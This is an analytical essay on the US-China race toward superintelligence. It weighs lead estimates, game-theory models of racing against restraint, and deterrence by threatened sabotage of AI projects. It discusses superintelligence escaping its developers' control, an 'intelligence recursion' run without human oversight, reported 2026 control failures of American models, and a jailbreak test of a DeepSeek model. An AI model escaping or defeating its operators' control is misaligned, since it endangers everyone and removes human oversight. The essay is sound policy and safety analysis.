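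Fearon applies the same reasoning to economic power. If one of two equal economies grew by 30% a year for a decade and the other by 3%, the first would end up about ten times as large. The United States is already far richer than North Korea and has thousands more warheads, but it can't safely invade. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The richer side may well lose if it cares less about what is at stake.

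Being first would still have value. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or territory that a nuclear power doesn't consider vital, for example if China tried to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A state that could find every hostile intrusion into its own networks while crippling its enemy's would also have a great advantage in a conventional war, at least briefly. These advantages are serious reasons to want a lead, but they fall short of the total dominance that Aschenbrenner predicts.

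Rendall and colleagues think Fearon is too quick to dismiss threats he cannot define. A threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses, for example, were hard to conceive of before modern medicine. This criticism is fair, but it does not justify racing. Fearon says that if AI could do anything, racing to acquire it would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power. A superintelligence that could defeat every countermeasure China devised might also defeat those of its American operators.

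How long it takes to put a new model to military use also matters. Anthropic says a government could field new abilities in targeting, hacking or coordinating drone swarms in "weeks, not years". Fearon expects long delays, because even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, trained crews and thousands of decisions on which people in different organisations disagree. Both could be right about different weapons. A state could use a newly discovered software flaw within days, but it could not build a worldwide network of submarine sensors that quickly. The abilities that would threaten a nuclear deterrent mostly need hardware, so a rival would probably have time to respond.

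### How large is the lead, and would it last?

Most estimates put American models somewhat more than half a year ahead of Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's figure of six to seven months comes from a late 2026 analysis that draws on several earlier studies. Amodei's upper limit of six to 12 months, from November, is an executive's judgement rather than a measurement. In May Anthropic put the lead at several months or more and stressed the uncertainty. Two months later it warned that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Comparisons of released models also exclude any models that developers are using only in-house.

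The lead in computing power is much larger. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures compare the two companies' annual output, not each country's stock of chips. They leave out Google's and Amazon's chips, which would widen the gap, as well as smuggled chips and the foreign data centres that Chinese companies can rent, which would narrow it. Anthropic also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, but only if it tightened its export controls.

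China is only half a year behind the United States despite having far fewer chips, partly because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. Even a large advantage in chips therefore gives only a limited lead. If the computing power behind frontier models, adjusted for better methods, grows by a factor *G* each year, a country with *R* times its rival's computing power is ahead by log *R* / log *G* years, other things being equal. If *G* is 10, an 11-fold advantage gives a lead of about 12 and a half months, and halving American computing power would shorten that lead by less than four months.

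China is also following the Americans, which ChinaTalk estimates roughly halves how far behind it would otherwise be. ChinaTalk prefers to call this "drafting" rather than "distillation", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader.

Anthropic expects the American lead to compound, because a developer with more chips can run more experiments and so discover better methods. This effect should strengthen as models do more of the research. But every improvement that the leader proves or sells also gives the follower something to copy, which helps the follower catch up. So far the two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* says China has continuously narrowed the gap in models despite remaining behind in chips.

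In 2024 Aschenbrenner feared that China would catch up by building more power stations and data centres than the United States and stealing American methods. A shortage of chips has held back China's construction, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how much it has stolen. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog's review of his forecasts, finds him more convincing on trends in computing and energy than on politics. He expected the government to tighten security around AI as the stakes grew, but it has instead loosened some export controls.

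A lead in models also may not be the lead that matters. Bauschard points out that American developers might have the best model while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Anthropic accepts in its paper that a country with slightly weaker models could come out ahead by adopting them faster.

### Is China racing, and would it stop?

Aschenbrenner does not expect governments to keep an agreement to slow down. Two governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to negotiate over it would also see that falling a few months behind might leave them behind for good. Each would be tempted to break the agreement and would fear that the other was about to.

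He may be right that China would not stop, but ChinaTalk argues that it would slow down, contrary to what many people assume. If American developers kept each new model in-house for six more months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power, or on using AI to automate research, would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. These estimates depend on China continuing to make much of its progress by following American work, and spies or departing employees could still pass on what American developers were doing in private. Even so, the estimates weaken the claim that any American slowdown would hand the lead to China.

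China is clearly competing in AI, though whether it is racing to superintelligence is a separate question. Anthropic says that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, and that the Chinese armed forces use DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Chinese developers complain that a lack of chips is holding their models back, and more of them now keep their best models private. The alleged distillation campaigns also suggest that China is competing.

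This evidence would look much the same if China only wanted a strong AI industry and a modern army. Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and say China's public statements and behaviour do not obviously suggest that it wants to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, who says US-associated actors have constructed almost all of the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Anthropic says China's AI+ programme prioritises spreading AI through the economy and the state. According to NDTV, Beijing has also avoided buying Nvidia's H200 chips in order to develop its own industry. That would be an odd choice if it expected the race to end within two or three years.

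Some evidence points the other way. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. A secret programme might also leave few public traces.

China's public response to Amodei's September proposal was hostile. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called it an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". The newspaper objected to American containment, but it neither announced a Chinese race nor offered to slow down. The leading Chinese developers had not answered Khanna's request to slow down.

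On balance, China seems to be competing hard but not racing to build superintelligence, though that could change quickly. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought the Communist Party had probably not yet grasped what AGI would mean, and expected it to make an enormous effort once it did. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could prompt China to start one.

### Would a Chinese victory be worse than haste?

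Aschenbrenner fears a dictatorship that never ends. Past dictators needed soldiers and police who might refuse orders, whereas a ruler with loyal robots and near-perfect lie detection would not. Anthropic makes a similar argument about "automated repression" and points to facial recognition and other surveillance in Xinjiang. Aschenbrenner wants the winner to be a society that can correct its mistakes. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, and he does not base his case on Americans having better ones.

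The reasoning is strong, but it applies to any government with that much power. Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly on superintelligence could produce a dictator at home. Elections and courts make this less likely in the United States than in China, but they might not prevent it if a president controlled an army and a police force that could not disobey.

How much extra risk of losing control is worth taking to prevent a Chinese victory depends on how bad each outcome would be. Suppose that hurrying cuts the chance of a Chinese victory from 30% to 20% but raises the chance of a permanent loss of control from 5% to 8%. Hurrying then makes sense only if a Chinese victory would be at least 30% as bad as losing control. Nobody knows the real probabilities. With these numbers, someone who expects loss of control to mean human extinction is much less likely to favor hurrying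 than someone who doubts it would do lasting damage.

If, as Fearon argues, American nuclear weapons would still deter China after it built superintelligence, a Chinese victory in the race would be bad for the United States and worse for many people in China, but it need not mean conquest. An American who accepts this argument should therefore tolerate less extra risk to win.

Amodei replies that a Chinese victory might lead to loss of control anyway, because Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing. Anthropic cites as evidence that only three of the 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

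The test shows that criminals could misuse the DeepSeek model more easily, not that the model is more likely to act against its own developer. The worst known failures of control in 2026 involved American models, mostly at American companies. China may have had similar failures without disclosing them, but the American record gives little reason to be confident that American companies are "carefully preventing" these risks.

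### When does a lead buy safety?

Rushing to gain a lead makes AI safer only if the leader later slows down. Aschenbrenner proposes to "cash in" part of the lead, for example by delaying six months during an intelligence explosion or by using a large share of computing power for alignment research. He expects a two-year lead to allow enough time for this, but not a two-month lead.

There is a good reason to save the delay for late in the race. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak to show the dangerous behaviour researchers needed to study. Current models are much more informative. He would use the extra time for alignment, testing, more careful operations and studying what happens inside models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. But late in the race is also when the prize looks closest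 and stopping is hardest. Somebody would have to recognise the right moment and persuade everyone else to give up an advantage they had spent years building.

The present lead is too small for either man's plan. A six-month delay would use up nearly all of a six- or seven-month lead. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, but he also thinks democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead, which by his figures is rarely more than a year. He needs either a much longer lead or a China that slows down too. Anthropic's proposed export controls are meant to lengthen the lead, and ChinaTalk's analysis offers some hope of a Chinese slowdown.

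A larger lead might also frighten China. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics, a research group, that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Anthropic argues instead that China will cooperate on safety more readily when the United States is well ahead. Aschenbrenner wants the leading country to impose an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that he doesn't explain how the United States would reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, or make China accept the rules afterwards.

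The lead also has to be secure. In another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says the scenario that most worries him is the theft of a model that can do AI research, just before an intelligence explosion. The thief could start its own explosion at once, and the Americans would lose the time they had meant to spend on safety. He therefore rejects the complaint that strict security slows research too much, arguing that it is better to move at 90% of full speed and keep the national advantage than to move at full speed and have everything stolen. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly cannot yet keep out the most capable state hackers, so by Aschenbrenner's reasoning security has to come before further speed, and the race with China is not a good reason to put it off.

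Finally, using the American lead over China requires some developer to slow down, and no single company controls that lead. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so a company that stopped for six months could fall behind its American competitors long before China caught up. The clearest example so far of a developer giving up some of its lead is Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, which is between an eighth and a quarter of the national lead on Amodei's figures. Google, meanwhile, had released four frontier models since mid-October.

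Anthropic's rules show how little delay one company is prepared to accept alone. It now waits 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to help with research on its successors, though safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence still relies on voluntary commitments. According to InfoCom, Amodei warns that one company backing out of its promises would be enough to put the public at risk.

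## What is the case for putting control and security ahead of being first?

People who put control and security ahead of being first usually argue that a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it, and that a superintelligence nobody can direct is no asset to the country that builds it and may endanger every other country too. Many who favour racing, including Aschenbrenner, accept the point about security but disagree with the advocates of restraint about whether a country can race and still keep control.

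The claims also lead to different policies. A government can improve its own developers' security without anyone's agreement, but that doesn't protect it from a rival's runaway model. People who accept the control claim therefore tend to want some kind of agreement with China.

### Three barriers to winning

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue for restraint using the premises of people who favour racing. They assume, without defending either assumption, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. They argue that anyone who believes both should expect a race to go badly, because the winner would have to avoid war, loss of control and the concentration of power at home.

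If China believed that an American superintelligence would cancel out its nuclear weapons, it might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this, and find a problem with each. China might not have realised what superintelligence means, but then the United States has no rival to race. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of that size would be visible in energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Or China might think it could still win, but then the race is close and nobody has time to spend on safety.

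Espionage makes the choice harder. The United States gains little by building a model first if China can steal it, as the Soviet Union stole secrets from the Manhattan Project. But China has more reason to attack if it cannot steal the model.

Katzke and Futerman take no view of how likely a state is to lose control of a superintelligence, but they argue that a decisive advantage would make the loss both worse and more likely. It would be worse because the system could defeat its owner too. It would be more likely because a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in ability, since gradual progress would give other states time to catch up or intervene. A sudden jump would leave researchers very little time to check whether their methods of control still worked.

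A country that avoided both war and loss of control could still become a dictatorship. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive a successful project, particularly a fast and secret one. This is a persuasive warning to citizens but a weaker reason to expect restraint, because the leaders who decide whether to race may also expect to be in charge of the result.

Katzke and Futerman describe the race between states to build advanced AI as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other is racing. Advocates of racing often treat it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both stopped. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races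 alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same, so they say verification could be far from perfect. But this low threshold depends on their assumption that mutual restraint is worth five times as much to a state as racing alone.

In a much less encouraging example from the same paper, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States would go ahead. An agreement would change that decision only if it made the United States more than 90% confident that China was holding back.

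The first assumption also weakens their argument. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, winning the race would be worth less, and China would have less reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman would not mind this much, because they oppose the race to superintelligence but don't object to a country wanting a general lead in technology.

### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues also list three risks: war, loss of control and, instead of concentrated power, the simpler worry that a country may lose a race it starts.

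Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack first. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues give more attention to wars that begin through misjudgement. Governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two rivals might each enter a crisis believing they were the stronger side. One of them might not know that hackers had already compromised its networks. A weaker nuclear state might also automate its launch decisions to keep up, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. These dangers can arise without a decisive advantage, so they remain even if Fearon is right.

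A race also makes it harder to keep control of AI. It leaves less time for alignment research and discourages rivals from sharing what they learn. The outcome for everyone may depend on the least careful project. A 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

How much danger a government will accept depends partly on how it sees defeat. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that the Cold War attitude of "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view during the Second World War. When colleagues feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than risk ending humanity.

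Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries share their alignment methods even if they agree on nothing else, because no state gains when its rival loses control of its AI. The United States set a precedent in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. However, the benefit may be smaller than expected. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model a technology race in which states deploy more powerful versions of a technology sooner when it is safer, which sometimes cancels the gain in safety.

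### Why rivals cut corners

Much of the formal work on AI races builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

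More enmity always raises the risk of disaster, and so, in most cases, do more teams. A higher *μ* lowers it, because skill then matters more than corner-cutting. The surprising result concerns information. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

- 0% if neither team knows how capable anyone is, itself included
- 33% if each team knows only its own capability
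- 42% if both teams know both capabilities

Knowledge is dangerous here because it lets the team behind work out exactly how much safety it would have to give up to overtake. The leader can work this out too, and cuts its own precautions just enough to stay in front. If the leader is ahead by 0.1 and enmity is full, it keeps a safety level of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. A leader ahead by 1 or more takes every precaution. Aschenbrenner could fairly cite this in support of a large lead, but it offers little reassurance to a country with a small one.

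Armstrong and colleagues found an exception: open information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend this model by letting luck affect who wins. In their version, shared knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge, except when a small lead almost guarantees victory. States compete less when they learn that the gap between them is wide, and this can outweigh the danger of learning that it is narrow. Their historical example is the Manhattan Project, which went ahead partly because nobody in Washington knew how far Germany had got. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

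Publishing measurements of American and Chinese progress could ease a race or intensify it. The American lead of somewhat over half a year is large if progress is steady, but small if an intelligence explosion is close.

### A worked example

A game with invented numbers shows what the two camps disagree about. Two equally matched states choose whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. Each values winning at 100, mutual restraint at 70 and the rival's victory at 0. If the winner loses control, which happens with probability *q*, both states get −100.

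A state that races alone has an expected payoff of 100 − 200*q*, which is more than 70 only if *q* is below 15%. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and expects 50 − 150*q*. A state that holds back while its rival races expects −100*q*. The table gives one state's expected payoffs for three illustrative cases.

| Chance that the winner loses control | Both hold back | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
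|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 80 | −10 | 35 |
| 20% | 70 | 60 | −20 | 20 |
| 20% with one racer, 50% with two | 70 | 60 | −20 | −25 |

At 10% this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. At a constant 20% it is a trust dilemma, in which a state does best by doing whatever its rival does. It should hold back only if it is more than 80% confident that its rival will too. If *q* were 40%, about 38% confidence would be enough.

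In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find the same divide using general symbols instead of numbers. If the expected gain from being first is larger than the shared harm from haste, each state does better by speeding up, whatever its rival does. If the harm is larger, mutual restraint becomes stable as well. They also model states choosing repeatedly until one builds AGI. Restraint is then easier to sustain if steady development brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. By that reasoning, an agreement becomes harder to keep as AGI approaches.

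Abraham and colleagues assume that one hasty country creates all the risk, and acknowledge that the game would change if two hasty countries created more. The last row of the table shows that case. A second racer raises *q* from 20% to 50%, perhaps because each state now cuts corners to beat the other. Joining the race then yields −25 and staying out yields −20, so staying out is best whatever the rival does.

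This is the most favourable result for putting control first, but with these payoffs it holds only if the second racer raises *q* above about 47%, more than double the risk from one racer. Nobody has measured how much a second racer adds. Following the advice would also mean letting a rival race on alone, with an 80% chance that the rival would win and keep control, and few governments would choose that over a gamble they might win themselves.

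### Does restraint survive the objections?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) raises a mathematical objection. If a disaster would hurt both sides equally, it drops out of the comparison between racing and waiting, leaving only the fear of coming second. In the worked example, this is true only against a rival that races. Joining in then improves a state's payoff by 50(1 − *q*), however bad the disaster would be. So fear of losing control will not restrain a government that is sure its rival is racing, unless it thinks that joining in would raise the risk. Against a rival that holds back, the disaster still affects the comparison, because the state would create the danger by racing.

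Whether a government should race therefore depends in large part on what it believes about its rival. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. The worked example leaves this out because both states choose at the same moment. In reality, a country that announces a race may end up in the last column of the table when it was hoping for the second.

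**Nobody knows *q*.** Experts disagree widely about it, and there is no past superintelligence from which to estimate it. The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If losing control scored −1,000 instead of −100, racing alone would beat mutual restraint only if *q* were below about 3%. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, makes the same point against the commentator Hunter Ash, who had written that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In the blog's model, where mutual restraint is worth 0, the threshold is 50% only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 10%.

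This helps the case for restraint, but it also shows that someone can easily get either answer by choosing the payoffs. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a course that governments can follow without settling the matter. Governments would concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever the pace, rather than on winning the race or slowing it.

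**A rival may think *q* is low**, and one confident government is enough to ruin an arrangement not to race, even if the other would have kept it. Suppose that one government puts *q* at 10% and the other at 20%. The first races whatever the second does. The second can predict this, so it races too.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) think that governments are taking the danger more seriously. They cite the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and had over 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park, and the AI safety institutes that followed. Most of this is evidence of what Western researchers, voters and officials say, and it reveals little about how much advantage Beijing or Washington would give up. Two of the paper's authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter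 and now campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The philosophy teacher notes that Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control in a recent speech, but admits that this is hard to interpret.

If confidence is the obstacle, evidence of control failures may reduce it. Governments have a reason to publish failures such as those of July 2026, even embarrassing ones, because a rival that learns from them may become less keen to race.

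**Restraint is hard to verify.** Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that arms control is rare in large part because inspections often reveal military secrets as well as cheating. They expect limits on superintelligence to be easier to verify than limits on AI in general, because a project to build it would need enormous data centres and look different from civilian work. Their later article in AI Frontiers, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), proposes combining intelligence on energy use with outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips.

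The claim that such a project would stand out looks weaker in 2026 than it did in 2024. Companies now sell their frontier models to the public and also use them to research the next generation. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to develop the next model. Katzke and Futerman concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with far fewer chips.

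Suppose *q* is 20% and a state needs 80% confidence that its rival isn't cheating. If it starts out thinking that cheating is as likely as not, a clean inspection gives it enough confidence only if inspectors would catch a cheat at least 75% of the time. That seems demanding but possible for large data centres, and out of reach for secret research on better training methods.

**A rival's victory may be much worse than 0.** Someone who expects permanent dictatorship might score it at −300, three times as bad as loss of control in this game. The game would still be a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. A state that races alone cannot be beaten by its rival, so the score for defeat does not affect whether it gains by breaking an agreement. But a lower score gives the state more reason to fear that its rival will break the agreement. With *q* at 20%, the confidence it needs that the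 rival will comply rises from 80% to about 94%.

The argument for holding back weakens more in the case where a second racer raises the risk to 50%. In that case, racing is again the best reply to racing if a state scores a rival's victory below about −9. The claim that a state should hold back whatever its rival does therefore holds only for people who would not mind a rival's victory very much, and few of those who want the United States to race are in that group.

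### When one side is ahead

The worked example treats the two states as equals, but the United States is ahead of China. Roussel and colleagues allow for this. In their model, a state that pauses to make its AI safe slows down but can still be first. A state that races is more likely to be first, but has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. They assume the 15% figure, basing it loosely on surveys of researchers.

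In one version of the model, the loser gets nothing, capability largely decides the winner, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both states paused. If only the laggard races, its chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. If both states think catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good, the leader does best to pause and the laggard does best to race. The laggard pauses too only if it thinks catastrophe is more than about 3.6 times as bad as victory is good.

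This result complicates the case for the United States slowing down alone, because pausing could be right for the United States and still leave China racing. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reach a related conclusion in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology, but a bitter rival that is not far behind cuts corners on safety. China may not see the contest as a bitter rivalry now, but if it did, a careful American lead would not be enough to prevent a disaster.

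Trade can also change the laggard's incentives. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, each side does better by keeping the pact than by breaking it, so nobody has to enforce it. With AI, it is difficult to find discoveries that are valuable to China but of no use in building superintelligence.

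### Does better security encourage racing?

Better security could make a race more tempting because it makes winning more valuable, even though security looks like the part of this debate on which everyone can agree. A country that expects its model to be stolen cannot expect to stay ahead for long, so it has less reason to hurry. Its rival also has less to fear from coming second.

Extending the worked example shows the effect. Suppose *q* is 10% and a rival steals the winner's model with probability *t*, after which both states get 50. Racing alone is now worth 80 − 45*t*. If *t* is 50%, racing alone is worth 57.5, less than the 70 from mutual restraint, and the states are in a trust dilemma. If better security lowers *t* below about 22%, racing alone is again worth more than mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma returns.

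There are good reasons to protect models even if the threat of theft could discourage racing. A thief may run a stolen model carelessly and increase the danger for everyone, but the calculation counts only the leader's lost advantage. The threat also discourages racing only if leaders take it into account, and there is little sign that they do. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept building frontier models despite the reported gaps in their security.

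Better security also makes it safer for a leading developer to use its lead for caution. A developer that expects to lose its lead anyway has a strong reason to use it quickly. Suppose that the developer wants to stop for six months to work on alignment. If a rival has a 10% chance of stealing the model in any month, the developer has only a 53% chance of getting through the pause without a theft. If security cuts the monthly risk to 1%, that chance rises to 94%.

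Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the race has already begun. If two states are both holding back, a sudden improvement in one side's security might look like preparation for a dash to superintelligence. But companies are already competing as fast as they can, so better security can do little to speed them up, and a lead that is safer from theft gives them at least the option of slowing down. Even so, China might attack an American superintelligence project if it could not steal the superintelligence, as Katzke and Futerman worry. That is a reason to improve security early and steadily, while the models are still far from threatening anyone's nuclear deterrent, rather than all at once at the last moment.

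## Could states deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects?

In a trust dilemma, each state holds back only if it expects its rival to do the same. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed that states could achieve restraint without trust by threatening to sabotage any rival project that looked like a bid for AI dominance, which would make starting one pointless. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) that discouraged nuclear attack in the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google.

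### How the threat would work

Suppose China is watching an American superintelligence project. If the project succeeds and the Americans keep control of it, they may be able to dominate China. If they lose control, the system may endanger China as much as the United States. China therefore has a reason to stop the project, whichever outcome is more likely. The United States would reason the same way about a Chinese project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds that loss of control should worry even a country's allies.

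Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", their term for recursive self-improvement without human researchers. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research 100 times as fast as a person. Even if the copies together sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. They think anyone who started such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it.

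A rival could respond in steps:

1. Espionage, such as reading the messages of a developer's staff.
2. Covert sabotage, which includes stealing weights, quietly spoiling a training run and making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

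Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that physical attacks would be necessary. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, so a developer might mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault.

They think this standoff already exists, because leading projects are easy to spy on and hard to defend, but that states would have to work to maintain it. In their view, rivals should tell each other what would provoke each step of escalation, build data centres far from cities and avoid attacking those that only serve customers. They should also agree not to fortify the largest data centres. Putting one underground would take three to five times as long as building it on the surface and could cost several hundred billion dollars. The standoff would give states some years to set up inspections.

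Unlike nuclear deterrence under MAD, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Later events have weakened that comparison. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, yet it was at war with the United States by March 2026, when it bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

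Deterrence is one of three aims in the strategy. It works only on people who weigh costs and benefits, so the second aim, non-proliferation, is to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small rogue states. Governments would track AI chips as they track enriched uranium, perhaps with chips that report their location and switch themselves off if smuggled abroad. The third aim is competitiveness, which includes building drones, attracting foreign scientists and making chips at home instead of relying on Taiwan. This partly conflicts with deterrence, because Hendrycks and Khoja count the fragile chip supply chain among the things that make sabotage possible, and a country with its own chip factories would be harder to cut off.

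### What deterrence needs

For the threat to work, at least five things have to be true:

- The rival can see the project.
- Both sides know roughly when sabotage would follow.
- Sabotage can stop the project.
- The delay lasts long enough to matter.
- The target believes the threat, and carrying it out does not start a war.

Nuclear deterrence does well on such tests, as Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A missile launch is unmistakable, the victim knows who fired, and enough of its weapons survive to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney think AI sabotage lacks most of these advantages. Hendrycks and Khoja object that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so critics should not judge it by the standards of MAD. They have a point about retaliation, but a threat to attack first still has to pass the five tests above.

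### Seeing the project and knowing when to act

A state can miss a rival's AI progress even though large data centres are hard to hide. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, the magazine that Hendrycks edits, notes that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, after years of American monitoring of Chinese AI. Much of R1's success came from better methods, which counting chips would not reveal.

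Spies can also see a threat that is not there. For example, American analysts might notice China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence. Suppose that in any year there is a 5% chance that a rival is making such an attempt, and that an intelligence agency would spot 90% of real attempts but also raise the alarm in 10% of the years without one. About two out of three alarms would then be false.

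Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They are right, but a government that has promised to act on alarms about rival projects is more likely to attack by mistake than one that has made no such promise.

Judging when a project has gone too far is just as hard. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis worries about "salami slicing", in which a developer moves towards automated research in steps too small to justify an attack. This fairly describes 2026, when even METR could say only that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's threshold for automated research. A Chinese analyst relying on intercepted messages would have even less evidence.

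Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can be vague and still deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Early, limited sabotage could also show a rival that it was approaching the point other states would not tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that under most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, though Abecassis thinks one could plausibly move too fast for a rival to respond.

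Abecassis also finds the plan circular. States would use the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections they cannot tell when to carry out the threat. He would rather draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which are easier to monitor. However, states would then be deterring advanced AI development altogether, including its benefits, and every leading developer is already well past such a line.

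### Would sabotage work, and for how long?

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He first made the argument with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would be easier, because frontier development depends on a few enormous sites owned by companies with lax security. The two sides may have different tasks in mind. An attacker can ruin one training run by hitting its site, but would have to hit many more to keep the developer from starting again elsewhere.

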